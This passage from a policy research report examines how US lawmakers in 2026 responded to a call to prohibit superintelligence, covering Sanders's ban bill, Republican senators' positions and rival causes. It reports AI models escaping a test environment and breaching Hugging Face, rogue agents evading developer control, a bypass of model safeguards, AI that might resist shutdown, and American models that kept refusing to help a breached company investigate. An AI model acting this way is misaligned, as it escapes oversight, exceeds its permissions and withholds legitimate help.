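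The definition doesn't seem to come from the Statement either. The summary refers to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, and it raises a concern about systems that can modify themselves. All of this closely follows the bill from Republican Senator Hawley and Senator Blumenthal, which was public more than three weeks before the Statement. The drafters had probably read the bill carefully.

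They may also have had help from campaigners other than FLI. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that ControlAI, which backed a proposed ban in the UK, said it was working with legislators in other countries on similar measures. The firm mentions Sanders's bill alongside that claim but doesn't say ControlAI worked on it, and no record was found that it did.

#### Who came to the senators' briefing?

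Sanders's contacts with FLI are easier to document. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 September that Tegmark and Hinton would attend a private briefing for senators a week later. The third guest would be Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated OpenAI's rogue agents. In his invitation, Sanders asked for "SERIOUS discussions" in Congress. He pointed to a viral post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, took the dangers seriously.

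The briefing took place on 16 September. According to a Fortune photo caption, Sanders and unnamed AI experts addressed it. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article for HuffPost's Greek edition, reports that Hinton came out of the closed meeting warning that there was perhaps a year left to set limits on AI.

Tegmark very likely attended too. Cirrone (2026) interviewed him after the briefing for *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, and he said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. But no record was found that he spoke at the briefing or that Cotra attended, and no list was found of the senators who did. Press reports called the briefing bipartisan, which may describe who was invited more accurately than who attended.

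The briefing could not have led to the ban, because Sanders had announced the ban 13 days earlier. FLI's conference in Washington on 15 September, the Pro-Human Assembly, also came too late. *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke there. These events show that Sanders and FLI were allies by mid-September. Tegmark's appearance on the April panel came early enough to have influenced the bill, as did Sanders's conversation with Hinton, whose warning Sanders quoted to the Senate in February.

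Even so, Tegmark told Cirrone after the briefing that he wanted an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines may be sold. An agency like that approves some applications, so it is much closer to the bill's rules for advanced AI and Russell's reading of the Statement than to a permanent ban.

The best-supported account is that Sanders's staff knew of the Statement by March, and that it gave them a ready-made example of respected scientists calling for prohibition. The public record doesn't show that it persuaded Sanders to propose a ban. The omission of the Statement's two conditions looks deliberate, or at least informed, since his earlier bill had quoted both.

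### How Washington received the bill

The sponsors made their announcement while the Senate was in recess until 14 September, so few of Sanders's colleagues were around to respond (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Axios called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban and reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. It added that even if his efforts failed, they showed that he saw an audience for much tougher AI policy.

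The Associated Press thought the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on even milder AI rules. Pinsent Masons also doubted that it would make headway. Almost any bill from two progressives was unlikely to advance in that Congress. The AP treated the proposal partly as a sign of where progressive Democrats were heading before the November midterms and the 2028 presidential race.

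Some of the bill's strongest supporters worked at AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. He wanted a ban "for the foreseeable future", although the ban he endorsed was permanent. The sponsors shared the endorsements with the Associated Press, presumably because they thought criticism from the industry's own employees would be persuasive.

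The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, did not support the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi to end reckless competition over AI. His position suggests that the bill was too strong even for some people who campaign on the dangers of AI. Roll Call doesn't report which provisions he objected to.

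Ro Khanna, the California Democrat who had asked about third-party checks at the June 2025 hearing on China, also proposed much less than a ban. In a statement on the day the bill was released, he called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Sanders and Casar would have wanted his support, because he is a progressive and was by then the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China. His statement was about the summit and doesn't show that he opposed their bill.

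Sanders wanted to criminalize superintelligence, but Trump described it as something to win. Speaking at the United Nations the day before, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

Republican leaders in Congress showed no sign of taking up the ban. In Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), published six days after the bill, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" on AI but no legislation. Senators were interested in smaller steps. Gold had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) on 10 September that members of both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within days. A senator alarmed by the summer's news could support such a bill without supporting the ban's prison terms for AI developers.

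#### Where the bill stands

On 23 September Roll Call described the proposal as "as-yet unnumbered", while Stan wrote that the sponsors had introduced it. Both could be right, because a bill's number can appear shortly after its introduction. No record was found of a number since then, or of a committee referral, hearing, vote or cosponsor. Axios called Casar a cosponsor, but a representative can't cosponsor a Senate bill, so he would have to sponsor a matching bill in the House.

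The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Sanders seems likely to try again. In a Senate speech at the start of December, he called AI a "national emergency" and said he looked forward to working with colleagues on legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He said he would "rather be safe than sorry", though he admitted he was no expert and that the experts' fears might prove misplaced.

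## Did the conservative signatories move Republican members?

Searches found no Republican member of Congress who, by early December 2026, had endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence or cited the Statement or one of its conservative signatories as a reason to act on AI. Several Republicans did ask for tougher AI rules in 2026, but they talked mostly about children, electricity bills, weapons and hacking. Those who went furthest had usually started pushing for them before October 2025.

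Private influence is hard to rule out, because a senator persuaded by Steve Bannon's podcast would have little reason to say so. But five senators are the best test of whether the Republicans with the most say over AI publicly moved towards the Statement that Bannon and Glenn Beck had signed. John Thune of South Dakota is the majority leader, and Ted Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee. Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn had fought the technology companies for years, and Jim Banks of Indiana wrote the Republican letter that came closest to the Statement's subject.

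| Senator | What they proposed after October 2025 | Main concerns | Closest they came to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Ban on companion chatbots for minors; company liability; halt to building data centres | Children, jobs, electricity bills, rogue AI agents | Sought a vote on his 2025 testing bill |
| Blackburn | A single federal AI law | Children, artists, alleged bias against conservatives | A testing programme, apparently borrowed from Hawley's bill |
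| Banks | Federal testing that covers more than hacking | National security | AI that improves itself without human help |
| Cruz | A draft law on catastrophic risk | Biological and nuclear threats | Nothing found |
| Thune | The same draft | Catastrophic risk, competition with China | Spoke of "consequential risks" when asked about an existential threat |

### Hawley moved, but towards a halt to data centres

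Hawley needed the least persuading. Six days after the Statement came out, he and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would stop companies from offering AI companions to minors. The timing is probably a coincidence, since Hawley had chaired a hearing in September 2025 at which bereaved parents described what chatbots had said to their children, and Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* traces his views on regulation to conversations with such parents. In early November, he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed requiring large employers to report layoffs caused by AI.

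Hawley's June 2026 essay for the Free Press had a more promising title, "AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It", but the passages quoted by the local blog Tony's Kansas City in *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (2026) are about which people should control AI. Hawley calls AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill" and objects to leaving the choices to venture capitalists and engineers in Palo Alto. Johnnie Moore, the evangelical signatory, had instead called superintelligent machines themselves immoral. Someone who sees AI as a tool will want to decide who controls it. That is a reason to regulate the companies, but not obviously a reason to ban the product.

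By September Hawley was talking about AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. He opened an investigation into OpenAI after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He and Blumenthal then asked congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger to computer systems, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley presented the request as modest, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

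At a hearing on rogue AI at the end of the month, he called for companies to be liable for the harm their models cause. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) reports that Democrats praised him and that Politico saw signs he was rebuilding alliances that had frayed after he voted against certifying the 2020 election. Liability would make companies more careful, but they could still build superintelligence if they thought the risk was worth taking. Because no one could sue after human extinction, liability is also a poor remedy for the disaster that many signatories fear most.

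Hawley's position changed most clearly on data centres. In March 2026 he said only that Bernie Sanders's bill to halt their construction "gets at" local worries about electricity and water. He was already more sympathetic than Warner, who called it "idiocy" (Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*). In November, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, Hawley urged his party to pass its own national moratorium before it lost its Senate majority.

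Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes Hawley's support for a moratorium as a reaction to the election, in line with his earlier positions. In February he had proposed making data centres supply their own power so that households would not pay for it. He was responding to voters' electricity bills, though a halt to construction would also slow AI development as a side effect and bring his position close to a bill that quotes the Statement in its findings.

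Few Republicans seemed ready to follow him even that far. The closest Newsweek found were Roger Marshall of Kansas, who said he would support local moratoriums, and Jon Husted of Ohio, who wanted technology companies to pay for the power they use. Matt Hasan, an economist, told the magazine that demanding accountability and being prepared to halt construction nationally "are not the same". Banning superintelligence would be an even larger step from either position.

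### Blackburn's federal law

Blackburn's quarrel with the AI industry's allies was public by the summer of 2025, more than three months before the Statement. She had negotiated with Cruz to shorten his proposed moratorium on state AI laws from ten years to five, with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. The deal collapsed within about a day. According to Axios (2025), critics objected to new wording that required states to show that their laws did not place an undue burden on AI systems. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reported that Blackburn then approached Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and that they wrote the amendment that removed the moratorium.

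Blackburn's own plan was to replace the patchwork of state rules with one federal law. She announced it in December 2025 and published a discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in March 2026. She said it would protect children, creators, conservatives and communities. Developers would owe users a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and override some state laws. Blackburn had earlier opposed blocking state laws while there was nothing to replace them. Her draft offered a replacement, so its override of state laws was less of a reversal than it might seem.

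Her draft also appears to include the testing programme from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. If so, its coverage of superintelligence came from a bill that was public before the Statement. No record was found of her proposing to prohibit superintelligence.

FLI still praised Blackburn's proposal. Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, listed the "groundbreaking proposal" as a sign that Congress was getting more serious, and said that groups across the ideological spectrum supported it. FLI had good reason to welcome any Republican bill with real obligations, but its praise shows that it would settle for much less than prohibition when dealing with Republicans. FLI's good relations with Republicans are therefore weak evidence that they wanted a ban.

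### Banks and AI that improves itself

Banks came closest to the Statement's subject. In a letter to the Trump administration in early June 2026, he asked the government to take into account, when testing the most advanced models, that AI might become able to improve itself without human intervention. Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported that he broadly supported the order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump had issued that week. He saw it as a blueprint for addressing other national security risks.

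Self-improvement is the most commonly proposed route from today's systems to superintelligence. A model that can do AI research might build a better model, which might then build a better one still, faster than people can check the results. Mark Beall, a signatory, had told a House committee in 2025 that the danger starts at about that point. Banks wanted officials to watch for self-improvement, so his letter clearly endorses the concern.

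His remedy was mild, though, because the testing he had in mind was voluntary. A company whose model began to improve itself could decline the test or carry on after failing it. He also didn't need Bannon or Beall to tell him about the problem. Anthropic was warning about it around the same time, and FLI published a response to the company on 8 June.

### The Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft

A draft law on catastrophic risk had the most powerful backers of any measure Republicans worked on in 2026. Thune and Cruz were negotiating it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. People involved told Semafor in September that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

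The senators never published their text, so its contents are known from people who had seen it or heard about it. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, drew on a Senate aide and lobbyists for Reuters. In their account:

- The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.
- The secretary could send government auditors to test a company's products.
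- The government could try to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could fight that decision in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

Thune described a milder arrangement in an interview for *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026). He said that companies could choose whether to take part in testing before release, while Democrats wanted to make it compulsory. The two accounts conflict on this point, the most important one, presumably because the negotiators were still arguing about it. The other dispute was over Cantwell's request that the Commerce Department have authority to write binding AI rules, which Thune worried would give the executive branch too much power. A ban on superintelligence would require the executive branch to have far more power than Cantwell's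 request, which already made Thune hesitate even with a president of his own party in office.

Cruz described a narrower scope, posting that the legislation would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", Gold reported. Those are mainly risks of people using AI to kill other people. An AI system that escaped human control might not be covered unless it posed a biological or nuclear threat.

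Thune was more open to the larger worry. When reporters asked in mid-September whether AI posed an existential threat to humanity, he spoke of "potential consequential risks" and said guardrails for frontier AI made sense to him. He also wanted a "light touch" and complained that some people always describe the worst case (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). A week later he told Kight, "I do think that the threats are real."

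The Statement can't have been the origin of this bill, because Thune and Klobuchar introduced an earlier version in 2023. The Commerce Committee approved that version in the last Congress. LaCasse (2026), citing Semafor's sources, wrote that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated the 2026 effort. The resignation may explain why the senators hurried in September. Thune also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had not signed the Statement, had called him to discuss safety and the bill.

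Semafor reported momentum in the talks on 10 September, but by the next morning Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far a bill should go. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, told Roll Call he did not see a solution reaching a vote. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled. Cruz said the committee could now consider a bill only in the weeks between the election and the new Congress, and added, "I'm frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

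No record was found that the three had introduced the bill by early December. When Republicans lose their majority in January, Cruz will lose his chairmanship and his control over what the committee considers.

### Agreement about children and states

Many Republicans agreed with some part of FLI's case. When Axios listed the disputes dividing Republicans on AI in March 2026, it named children's safety, copyright and data centres, but not superintelligence. None of the child-safety bills then before Congress would have delayed superintelligence, because they governed what companies could offer to minors, not what they could build.

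Support for state powers is even weaker evidence, because a senator who objects to Washington overruling Tennessee or Utah has, if anything, a reason to be wary of a national ban. Hawley was one of several Republican senators who resisted the attempt to block state AI laws in late 2025, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*. He and Rand Paul of Kentucky had opposed the earlier attempt in June, but it is hard to imagine Paul, a libertarian, voting for a new federal ban on any technology.

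The Republican proposals on loss of control stop well short of a ban. Nathaniel Moran of Texas joined Ted Lieu in a bill that would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Moran had asked about AI that "we can't control" at the June 2025 hearing, so his concern predates the statement. The bill would allow companies to build superintelligence if they could turn it off. The signatories doubt that anyone could be sure of that, since a system much cleverer than its operators might anticipate attempts to shut it down.

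Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would make large developers publish plans for handling catastrophic risk and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Some AI safety advocates opposed the bill because it would override state laws.

### The coalition without Republican members

FLI kept the left–right alliance together after the Statement. It ran an advertising campaign in February 2026, but no record was found of a Republican member responding to it. On 4 March it announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* lists Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America among the signers.

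One clause of the Declaration repeats the Statement's demand with both its conditions. Others deal with children, concentrated power and companies' legal responsibility for harm. This range made the Declaration easier to sign than a text about superintelligence alone, but it made the signatures harder to interpret, because a church group might sign for the clauses on children and simply accept the one on superintelligence. We found no record of a sitting member of either party endorsing the Declaration.

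Five days later the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did win over a prominent Republican, on a much narrower subject. According to FLI's *Media room*, Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. His decision shows that FLI could get a hearing from conservatives when it talked about families, but not that he had a view on prohibiting superintelligence.

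The Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September was the coalition's biggest effort to reach Congress. FLI says more than 650 people came. According to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (Javaid, 2026), the aim was to persuade Congress to work faster on AI.

Neither of the two sitting members known to have spoken, Sanders and Trahan, is a Republican. Sanders said the public had had almost no say in the AI revolution and that Congress had failed to act under both parties. He also called the president's ignorance of the subject embarrassing (Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una “Asamblea Pro-Humanos” y reclaman regulaciones* (2026)). Fair or not, that remark can't have made the platform more inviting to Republicans. Trahan promoted the FRONTIER Act, which she said should "just be the start". She wanted the Commerce Department to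 handle AI safety in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch that Tuesday.

Bannon may also have been asking Republicans for something milder than the statement he signed. In May 2026 he joined a letter to Trump that called for testing and government approval of powerful models before release. If he influenced Republicans that year, it was more likely toward supporting testing. That was roughly Banks and Hawley's position, though Hawley held it before Bannon did.

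### Trump and the race for superintelligence

Republicans who wanted to restrain AI also had to deal with the president. On 14 September, the day before the Assembly, Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax, "no different from RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA" and his impeachments. That comparison turned a technical question into a test of loyalty. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

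When Trump told the United Nations eight days later that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", he seems to have been using the word more broadly than the Statement does. Roll Call reported that he had decided to call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Used that way, the term includes chatbots and everything else the industry sells. The speech is therefore poor evidence that Trump had weighed the dangers of a system cleverer than all humans and decided to build it. It still made the Statement harder to support for any Republican inclined to do so, because a ban on "superintelligence" now sounded like a ban on AI, and like giving up a race that the president said America was winning.

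Speaker Mike Johnson took much the same position. He said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that companies could regulate themselves, and that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because China would catch up. The day before, he had conceded that Congress "may need to do something". He controlled what the House voted on, and he sent members home for six weeks without acting.

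Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI companies. Overriding a veto in the Senate would have taken the votes of at least 20 of the 53 Republicans, even if every Democrat and independent voted in favour. A Republican who backed a ban would have angered the president over a bill that was almost certain to fail.

Thune thought Trump was "not really dug in" and was reacting partly to "paranoia and noise around the subject". He had spoken to the president privately, so his reading deserves some weight, though as a majority leader with a bill to pass he had reason to sound hopeful. Trump's own statements give it some support. Hardin noted in May that Trump had expressed some support for a kill switch after learning what Anthropic's Mythos model might do to the financial system. Trump also said he would have signed Husted's bill on data centres and electricity costs, which Democrats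 blocked. This suggests a Republican could take a fairly tough line on AI as long as it didn't slow the AI race.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, openly rejected the word "hoax". But even he wanted regulation to begin with the industry, which he thought should start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to police itself.

Bannon's signature should have been most useful to Republicans worried about losing a primary, but Trump has far more influence over primary voters. Hawley, whom Axios calls a potential presidential contender in 2028, may be thinking further ahead. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist, told Politico that politicians who seize on AI will probably "reach beyond their base". Trump can't run again in 2028, so Republicans seeking the nomination will be freer to disagree with him about AI.

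## What else could explain the change in Congress during 2026?

Several Democrats besides Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar took a harder line on AI in 2026. When they gave reasons, they mostly cited events after the Statement came out: powerful new models, a security breach by OpenAI's agents, and warnings from people who worked at AI companies. By December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills to regulate frontier AI, none of which would prohibit superintelligence.

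### What would show that the Statement changed a position?

Four kinds of evidence could connect a member's new position to the Statement:

1. The member cites it. This is the most direct evidence, although politicians sometimes cite whatever supports a decision they have already made.
2. FLI or a signatory briefed the member first. That shows an opportunity for influence, but signatories talk to Congress about plenty of other things.
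3. The wording matches. Few people would write "strong public buy-in" by chance, whereas anyone worried about AI might write "existential threat".
4. The change came soon after 22 October 2025. A delay of a week would be suggestive, but a delay of a year tells us almost nothing.

The wording test can also miss real influence. The Center for AI Safety titled its newsletter item on the Statement "Bipartisan Coalition for Superintelligence Moratorium", though FLI had asked for a prohibition. A member of Congress who learned of the Statement from that newsletter might talk about a moratorium and never use FLI's words.

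Any member who toughened their position in 2026 did so after the Statement, so the timing alone proves little about its influence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that the Statement influenced a particular member. If 70% of influenced members would toughen their positions during 2026, and 60% of the others would too because of the year's events, then seeing the member do so raises the chance only to about 11.5%. If 20% of influenced members would cite the Statement and 1% of the others would, a citation would raise the chance from 10% to about 69%, and the lack of one would lower it only to about 8%.

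If people who had no sympathy for the Statement also changed their positions, something else probably influenced everyone.

### The events of 2026

#### April: Mythos

Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the AI policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. He saw the shift most clearly among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Hardly anyone would credit the Statement with changing their minds. Members of Congress were reading the same news about Mythos, so it could have changed minds there too.

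On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable whose speakers included Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official and a signatory of the Statement. Many members openly worried about Mythos, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith that Congress would act, and imagined a house on fire in ten years' time.

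The roundtable barely meets the second test for the members who attended. According to the article, Beall warned that America could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored key national security concerns. That falls well short of a call for prohibition, and Mythos seems to have alarmed the members more than he did.

#### June: the restrictions on Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

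Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the order gave no details of the security concern, which it understood to be a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

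After this episode, members could want a federal law either because they thought the models were dangerous and needed firmer controls, or because they thought the order was arbitrary and wanted clearer limits on officials. Support for federal rules is therefore weak evidence that a member feared superintelligence, and even weaker evidence that the member had read the Statement.

#### July: the breach and the employees' letter

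On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. The models had left the test environment and broken in without instructions to do so.

The breach gave campaigners a real incident to point to. Nine days later, a group of them wrote to Trump that "we could not have asked for a clearer warning shot" and asked for a federal investigation with independent auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published the letter. Even Hamza Chaudhry of FLI, the organisation behind the Statement, signed it, using the breach to argue for much less than a ban.

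The breach has to pass the same tests as the Statement, and it doesn't explain everything that followed it. Two bipartisan House bills on AI safety appeared on 23 July. The text of one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), bears a timestamp from the morning of 22 July, less than a day after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Nobody could have written a draft that long overnight, so the breach can't be why the sponsors started writing the bill, though it may have helped them win support for it.

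On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They feared that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the results.

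Their letter calls for a way to slow AI development, but leaves open whether or when to use it. Unlike the Statement, it doesn't call for anyone to stop building anything. Mowshowitz thought this was one of the letter's cleverest features, because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. The heads of the leading AI companies hadn't signed the Statement, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed this letter, and both companies endorsed it.

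The letter's signers also worked at companies developing the technology. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they included senior executives. By one count, signers made up about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the letter doesn't show what most employees thought. But it gave members of Congress a way to support slowing AI without contradicting the industry.

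Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a "historic tipping point" and attributed it to "a summer of extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities". This was one journalist's judgement within two days of the letter, but it fits the dates.

#### September: a resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he no longer thought it possible to develop the technology safely. According to Common Dreams, he said that people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and accused them of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

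Coxon's warning is the rival cause closest to the Statement in content. A member who began talking about superintelligence and extinction that month could have taken both ideas from him. Gold reported that Coxon had "jolted awake" some lawmakers before Congress returned to Washington, and within a week Solender described "AI panic" on Capitol Hill.

The panic was limited. Common Dreams quotes Paul Williams, who runs a public policy group, complaining that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings planned for the next four months. The committee's top priority was a bill on college sports.

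#### November: the midterm elections

Every House member seeking another term faced voters on 3 November, so they had reason to respond to public worries about AI whether or not they shared them. Their statements from the summer and autumn are hard to separate from the campaign. The election put less pressure on senators. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat who became much more vocal about AI in September, doesn't face re-election until 2030.

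The result also gave Democrats a reason to write bills. They take control of both chambers in January 2027, and two of the three bills from late November and early December have only Democratic sponsors. Those bills came so late that they were almost certainly meant for the next Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes op-eds in which two members have since made the electoral argument openly. Lori Trahan argued that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to give voters the guardrails they were asking for. Nathaniel Moran wanted Republicans to offer safeguards that still let America move fast.

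### What did other Democrats cite?

#### Josh Gottheimer

Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey openly acknowledged the influence of the employees' letter. On 4 August, a week after it came out, his office published *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In it, he named the letter, gave the number of signers and repeated its request almost word for word. His response meets the tests of citation, wording and timing, but for that letter rather than the Statement.

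Even here, the letter was only part of the cause. Gottheimer first cited that summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that AI needed "clear, mandatory rules of the road". The employees hadn't asked for mandatory rules, so he seems to have based that demand on the incidents, and his support for an international effort on the letter.

His example makes other members' silence about the Statement slightly more telling, because it shows that a member who finds an open letter useful may well say so. But "Pacing the Frontier" was a week old and in the news, while the Statement was more than nine months old.

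The employees' phrase also spread to state legislators. On 4 September the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier of AI development", in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wanted the companies to cooperate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" progress on capabilities. That condition looks a little like the Statement's demand for consensus on safety, but the legislators' wording came from the employees. The only comparable trace of the Statement's wording found in Congress is in Sanders's March data-centre bill.

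#### The senators' August letter

On 3 August, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration. They called the Hugging Face breach "a dramatic example" of the risks and said the government "cannot be passive". Much of the letter, though, is about the June restrictions. The senators feared that sudden, secretive orders would push customers towards Chinese models (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). They noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June order, and that the company breached in July had relied on a Chinese model to investigate because American ones kept refusing to help.

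The senators asked nine questions about who decides which models are too dangerous, and under what law. They wanted a statute with predictable rules, so the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) opened with the uncertainty facing industry and national security.

This letter is evidence against the Statement as the cause. The senators did mention "misalignment in the models themselves", meaning AI that pursues aims its makers never intended. But they also wrote that America wins by "building, deploying, and scaling" the most capable and trusted systems. Senators persuaded that nobody should build superintelligence would at least have excluded it from those systems. Coons could sign without changing his mind, since he had introduced a resolution on American dominance in AI two weeks after the Statement.

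#### Ro Khanna

Ro Khanna of California moved further. At a hearing in June 2025, he only asked whether some high-risk uses of AI needed outside checks. Gold reported that by 10 September 2026 he had posted a five-step plan that included certification of new models, legal liability and criminal penalties for companies, and a new federal agency.

Khanna's plan differs from a ban because it would allow the sale of a superintelligent system that passed certification. The timing suggests that he was responding to Coxon's warning or the summer's incidents. He may also have drawn on the ban that Sanders and Casar had announced the week before, with its own new department and criminal penalties. If they influenced him, the Statement might have had some indirect effect through Sanders's office, which had used it in March. But that explanation involves many steps, almost all of them with gaps in the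 evidence, and Khanna left out the part of their bill that most resembles the Statement.

#### Adam Schiff

Schiff changed his emphasis within six weeks. He had signed the rather businesslike August letter, but on 13 September he asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel as we hurtle towards AGI". *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) began with that week's news and warnings, then turned to "rogue collusive AI agents" escaping their developers' control.

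He also wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI and had heard about the "existential threat to humankind for years". Many of the companies and their workers are in his state. If his memory is right, he knew the argument well before October 2025, and the Statement could have added only its signatories' names. His urgency was new in September, and he gave recent reasons for it.

#### Lieu, Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda

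Ted Lieu, another Californian, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in 2023, and on 23 July 2026 he and Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the government slow down a dangerous system as well as shut it off, according to a release from Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

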